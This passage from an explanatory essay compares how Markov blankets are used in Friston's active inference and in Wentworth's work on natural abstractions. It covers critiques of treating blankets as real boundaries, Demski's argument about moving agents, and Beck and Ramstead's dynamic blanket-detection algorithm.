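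| Stationarity | Friston's synchronous blanket needs it; blankets made of histories don't | Friston and colleagues; Rosas and colleagues |
| Sparse coupling | It gives a blanket over time, but not generally at one moment | Virgo and colleagues |
| Four-way partition | Every cut has incoming and outgoing messages, but variables can change roles | Derived |

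## What the two uses claim about objects and agents

A theorem about Markov blankets applies to whatever variables someone has written down, so it doesn't show that a blanket among them is the boundary of anything in the world. Friston's theory takes some blankets to be the boundaries of cells, organisms and other things, whereas Wentworth's blankets can pass through empty air.

### From a model to a boundary

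Bruineberg and colleagues call the original concept a "Pearl blanket" and the boundary in active inference a "Friston blanket". They compare a Pearl blanket to the contour lines on a map, which help people to read the map but aren't part of the landscape. A Friston blanket would be part of the landscape, like a river. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. Conditional independence is a relation between variables in a model, so a Pearl blanket is a feature of a model.
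2. Scientists choose a model by weighing accuracy against simplicity, given their data and the question they want to answer. Different choices can give different blankets.
3. Finding a blanket in a model therefore doesn't show that the real system has a boundary there.
4. To show that, one needs a reason to think that this particular model captures the system's real divisions.
5. The mathematics of blankets provides no such reason, so it has to come from further technical and philosophical assumptions.

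They suspect that those assumptions may do all the interesting work.

Their example for the second step is the knee-jerk reflex. Neurons in the spine respond both to a motor command from the patient's brain and to the tap of a doctor's hammer. If the motor command is an internal state, its blanket includes the spinal neurons (its child) and the hammer (the child's other parent). The doctor's hammer is then part of the patient's boundary. A finer model would put the stretched tendon between the hammer and the neurons. The tendon would replace the hammer in the blanket, and the boundary would move back inside the leg, even though the patient had not changed.

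Friston's 2013 paper includes a simulation that became the model for many later claims about boundaries. Particles move through a viscous fluid under short-range forces, and a third of them exert no electrochemical force on the others. At the end, Friston recorded which particles affected which electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected as internal states and found their blanket by Pearl's rule of parents, children and spouses. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues object that he ignored the Newtonian forces in the simulation and that another threshold for counting a connection would have produced a different network. They also find this arrangement unsurprising, because particles that interact only at short range will have their blanket nearby.

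They see three ways to get from such a model to a claim about the world. A literalist holds that the world is a network of probabilistic variables. A realist holds that blankets represent real boundaries. An instrumentalist claims only that modeling the world this way is useful. They think that the first two positions need independent arguments and that the third is safe but less interesting.

Some realists count only the blankets of systems that minimise free energy. This restriction doesn't narrow the set much, because one can describe even a Watt governor, the device with spinning weights that regulates a steam engine, as minimising free energy.

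### One concept or two

In *The empire strikes back* (2021), Maxwell Ramstead, a collaborator of Friston's, denied that there are two kinds of blanket. He argued that both uses of the term refer to a set of variables that makes two other sets independent, one in a fixed collection of variables and the other in a system that changes over time. He compared this to the number 1, which is the same number whether it is treated as a natural number, with no others between it and 2, or as a real number, with infinitely many between them.

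He is right about the definition, but the comparison also shows why the distinction matters. A theorem about the natural numbers can be false for the real numbers, so anyone who applies it there has to check that it still holds. Similarly, Pearl's rule guarantees independence in a graph without loops, but not for the present state of a changing system.

Ramstead also defended instrumentalism, the view that scientific models are useful fictions. He treats the free energy principle as a branch of physics with no special claim to describe what exists. Bruineberg and colleagues accept that this position is consistent but doubt that many people in the field hold it. They point out that in 2019 Ramstead and colleagues called their own claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological". Ramstead replied that the 2019 work was about building scientific models of boundaries. Either way,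 by defending instrumentalism he concedes that the mathematics alone can't settle where an organism ends.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, accept the warning against confusing models with the world, but see a continuum between tool and reality. A biologist might first use a blanket as a convenient way to analyse a cell, then add to the model that the cell produces its own membrane, and later add the limits that apply far from equilibrium. With each addition, the biologist makes more specific claims about the mechanisms at work. The blanket still describes the part of the model concerned with the boundary.

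This seems the better reply because it explains how to test a claim about a boundary. A blanket model of a cell implies that the outside affects the contents only through the membrane, and an experiment could refute that. However, the evidence then comes from the additions and the experiments, which the fifth step already allows. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call the additions assumptions or parts of the model.

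Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, takes the more realist position that blankets need not be mere tools. He adds that whether they are real depends on how physics distinguishes a system from its environment, and that this requires a realist view of science. Bruineberg and colleagues ask for a further premise of this kind.

### Wentworth's graph and the world

Wentworth's blankets have the same form as Pearl's, since both separate variables in a causal graph without loops. But he regards the graph as more than a convenient summary of data. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *15 - Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he said that our universe's causal graph follows the structure of spacetime, where things interact directly only with what is nearby.

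A reader of Wentworth's research worried that human choices of simulation and mathematics would bias the abstractions he found. Wentworth replied that information at a distance is more a property of the universe than of the observer, and compared it to the conservation of energy. Aliens who did physics very differently would still have to respect that law, or their predictions would be wrong.

In Bruineberg and colleagues' scheme, this is realism about the graph, which does not imply realism about blankets. Wentworth said on AXRP that a blanket can be any surface, or something more abstract, as long as everything passing between the inside and the outside goes through it. A sphere in empty air is as good a blanket as a sphere around a toaster, so he doesn't assume that a blanket marks the boundary of an object.

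The layers are like contour lines on a map. A cartographer chooses their spacing, but that choice doesn't change how steep the hill is. Similarly, Wentworth's claim is about which information gets through the layers, not where they are drawn. That information also depends on direction, as the slope of a hill does. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, imagined a house with two directional antennas, one transmitting *The Simpsons* and the other the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth agreed that blankets drawn along different beams would give different abstractions. He said that the cartoon is then a natural abstraction local to one cone of air, much as a gear's speed of rotation is local to the gear.

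The charge of confusing model and world does apply to his graph, and he answers part of it by appealing to locality. In the knee-jerk example, the blanket moved because the modeller chose to include the tendon. Whether influence can travel faster than light doesn't depend on the modeller's choices. If the graph has a variable for the complete state of every small region of spacetime, its missing arrows are claims about physics that experiments can test.

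However, locality does not single out any particular blanket. One commentary on the article by Bruineberg and colleagues discusses the possibility that fundamental reality is a single huge Bayesian network. There would then be a fact about where the real blankets are, but there would be far too many of them, and they would overlap. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants blankets to pick out living things, but not for Wentworth, who only needs there to be plenty of them.

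Two parts of the charge remain. One is the choice of variables. Locality in the finest description of the world doesn't guarantee that coarser quantities, such as the average temperatures of rooms, have the same missing arrows. The other is that mutual information depends on a probability distribution, and probabilities usually describe what someone knows. If someone has just measured the toaster's temperature exactly, no layer of air gives them any further information about it, but the toaster's energy is the same whoever has measured it. Wentworth could answer that all realistic observers are ignorant of nearly the same things, such as the exact positions of molecules. That would support his claim that this information is *more* a property of the universe than of the observer, though the comparison with energy still seems too strong.

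### Agents that move

Wentworth does need a boundary when he turns to agents. One example he gave in the AXRP interview is the bacterium *E. coli*, which tracks the concentration of sugar as it swims. The bacterium keeps going if the concentration is rising, but if the concentration is falling, it stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Biologists describe this as gathering information and making decisions, but their mathematical models contain only chemical dynamics. Any mathematical account of the bacterium as an agent has to specify which part of the world is the bacterium. Wentworth said physics has no fundamental barrier around the bacterium and that the boundary of an agent is itself an abstraction.

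Abram Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, argued that Markov blankets can't provide this boundary. He credited the argument to Sam Eisenstat.

Suppose a causal graph has one variable for each small cube of water at each moment, and a blanket is a fixed set of these variables. If the bacterium stays still or follows a known path, one can choose variables that surround it at every moment. But if the sugar determines whether the bacterium will be in the left-hand or right-hand cube a second from now, a region must include both cubes, and therefore some water, to be certain of containing the bacterium. If the bacterium moves one cube to the left or right each second, it could be in any of 11 cubes after ten seconds, so a region certain to contain it then must also contain at least ten cubes of water.

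Waiting to see where the bacterium goes doesn't help. Demski pointed out that whether a set of variables is a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the variables' values. Once someone knows all the values, every variable is trivially independent of every other, so any set is a blanket. The only solution he could see was a model with a variable for the agent itself at each moment, wherever it is. But someone who can build that model already knows what the agent is and doesn't need a blanket to find it.

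### Blankets that are not cuts

Wentworth replied that this argument works only against structural blankets. A statistical blanket can be a complicated function of the whole physical state. For example, "the temperature of the bacterium's surface" depends on different cubes of water in different possible histories.

Demski accepted this and marked his essay "no longer endorsed". *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* preserves an earlier summary of his doubts, which its author had removed from another essay after Demski changed his mind. The author added that three other alignment researchers strongly disagreed with the criticism.

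Wentworth was less satisfied with his own reply and, expecting Demski to push back, raised an objection himself: to know which function is the blanket, we must presumably have already conditioned on where the agent is. He still thought that agents' boundaries are basically Markov blankets, but that the simplest version leaves out something about the agent's location. Demski disagreed with the objection, because someone can know that skin temperature and similar variables form a blanket without knowing where the skin is.

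A simple example suggests that Demski and Wentworth each had a point. A robot takes ten steps across a snowfield, each equally likely to be east or west. A counter inside the robot tracks its position, and the robot leaves a dent in the snow where it stops. The counter and the dent share about 2.7 bits of information. The temperature of the robot's surface is a well-defined variable wherever the robot goes, as Demski said, but it carries none of those 2.7 bits, so it isn't a blanket. The surface temperature and the robot's position together do form a blanket. The blanket of a moving thing therefore generally has to include its position, which fits Wentworth's suspicion about what was missing.

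Giving up the causal graph can also lose the distinction between an agent's inputs and outputs. Demski had aimed his essay mainly at Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, who wanted to use blankets to define them. The arrows that cross a structural blanket show what enters and what leaves, but a statistical blanket needn't have directed arrows. For example, the robot's inside and outside would also be independent given their starting states and a complete log of everything that crosses its surface. Probabilities alone can't distinguish this log from the surface, even though covering the robot's sensors would change what it does and editing the log afterwards wouldn't.

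This matters for the goal described in *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, a mathematical definition of trying not to violate another agent's boundary. In the discussion of Demski's essay, one reader suggested building a higher-level causal model with variables such as skin temperature. An intervention in that model would have to correspond to some intervention on the underlying physics. This would restore inputs and outputs, but someone would still have to find the right higher-level variables.

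### Detecting a moving blanket

Researchers in active inference faced a similar problem with flames, which persist while their matter changes. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, by Jeff Beck and Maxwell Ramstead, presents an algorithm that takes observations of many small elements, such as points along a fuse, and labels each element at each moment as object, boundary or environment. A few hidden variables summarise the elements with each label.

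The hidden variables at each moment are a linear function of those at the previous moment, plus noise. The algorithm fixes some coefficients at zero so that the object's variables and the environment's variables can't affect each other directly. An element must become part of the boundary before it can change from object to environment. The set of boundary elements therefore depends on what happens, unlike Demski's fixed set of nodes. The hidden variables form a small causal model at a higher level, rather like the one Demski's reader suggested.

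Beck and Ramstead accept that having a blanket doesn't make something an object, because every microscopic element has one at every moment. They therefore add a principle of parsimony, which favours the division that gives the simplest description of the whole system. They ran the algorithm at least ten times on each system and kept the result with the best Bayesian score, which rewards accuracy and penalises complexity. For three of their four test systems, the best or most common results were:

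| System | Object | Boundary | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newton's cradle with five balls | Swinging balls, on either side | Balls in the middle of a collision | Balls nearly at rest |
| Burning fuse | Flame | Front and back of the flame | Burned and unburned fuse |
| Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system | Positions on the left-hand loop | Passage between the loops | Positions on the right-hand loop |

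An older method with a fixed blanket found a single object centred on the cradle's middle ball, however many balls were swinging. In another common result for the cradle, the new algorithm labelled the stationary balls as a boundary between the ones swinging on the left and right. For the fuse, its internal variables tracked the release of heat, while the environment's variables tracked the position of the flame. Some runs labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

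The fourth system was a simulation of particles that gather into something like a cell. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five: the initial disorder, a simple and a complex membrane, and a loose and a tight nucleus. Some of these are successive stages of the same part. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept changing labels.

Most of these divisions look sensible, which was one of the aims. But the algorithm assumes a blanket and looks for the best one, so its success doesn't show that the system had a blanket before anyone modelled it. In the Lorenz result, for example, the data describe one moving point, which is "object" at some times and "environment" at others, so there is never an inside and an outside at the same moment. Beck and Ramstead also say that the algorithm isn't yet reliable for prediction, partly because it treats nonlinear effects as noise.

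Beck and Ramstead's use of parsimony supports Bruineberg and colleagues' argument that blankets are not enough without a further assumption. They write that choosing among the possible blankets requires stepping outside the logic of the free energy principle. They claim only that good labels help with prediction and compression, not that the labels have any metaphysical significance. The word "proton", for example, lets physicists predict how something will interact without considering the particles inside it.

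This is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis, since both involve finding small summaries that leave out internal detail. But Beck and Ramstead's score rewards a summary for predicting all the observations, including those made inside the object and at its edge, while Wentworth's criterion keeps only information that remains relevant far away. A flicker at the edge of a flame might therefore count under Beck and Ramstead's score but not under Wentworth's criterion.

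### A rock has a blanket too

*One person's modus ponens* (Ramstead, 2022) cites Sakthivadivel's work on weak blankets to answer critics who say that some interesting systems have no blanket. But if nearly every large system has a blanket, having one can't be what distinguishes agents from other objects.

One alignment researcher raised this problem with the example of a rock, which also has a clear boundary, usually one that lasts longer than a living thing's. The researcher has used active inference to describe agency, treating a goal as a strong expectation that the agent fulfils by acting, as when someone expects to be well fed and therefore eats. The researcher considered requiring agents to exchange a moderate amount of information with their surroundings, which would exclude rocks for exchanging too little and pure noise for exchanging too much. This requirement seems too weak, because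 a windowpane also passes on a moderate amount of information.

A reader replied that rocks are less robust than they look. A hammer blow destroys a rock's blanket, whereas an injured person survives by acting to keep their internal states within certain limits. This distinction is better, but it depends on what the person does to maintain the boundary.

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) likewise treats separation by a blanket as only the first condition in active inference's account of agents. Another condition is that the interior should be in a nonequilibrium steady state, where a continuing flow of energy or matter keeps the interior's statistics constant. A rock at the same temperature as its surroundings fails this condition, but a steadily burning flame could meet it.

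### Contact between the two traditions

Alignment researchers have discussed active inference, often critically. Demski cited Friston and recommended the critique by Bruineberg and colleagues, but treated the alignment theories he was attacking as unrelated to Friston's. *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, from the same forum, objects to the principle as a grand theory of the whole brain, for reasons that have little to do with blankets. Its author has no objection to the hypothesis that part of the brain performs approximate Bayesian inference, because that could turn out to be true or false, but thinks the grand theory lacks this kind of substance.

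There is less sign of interest in the other direction. Beck and Ramstead's paper is about finding compact summaries of complicated systems, but none of the 49 works in its reference list is by Wentworth or about natural abstractions.

The two traditions came closest in the discussion of Demski's essay, where one commenter gave much the same account of moving blankets as Beck and Ramstead. Both stated that the intersection of two variables' blankets is a blanket, which another reader rightly doubted. In a chain of seven variables, the blanket of the second is the first and third, and the blanket of the sixth is the fifth and seventh. These blankets share no members, so their intersection is empty, and an empty set screens off nothing in a chain where all the variables are dependent. The union of the two blankets does screen off the second and sixth variables from the rest of the chain.

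These exchanges concern definitions and examples. None of them derives a result in active inference from the telephone theorem or natural latents, or a result about abstractions from a result about free energy.
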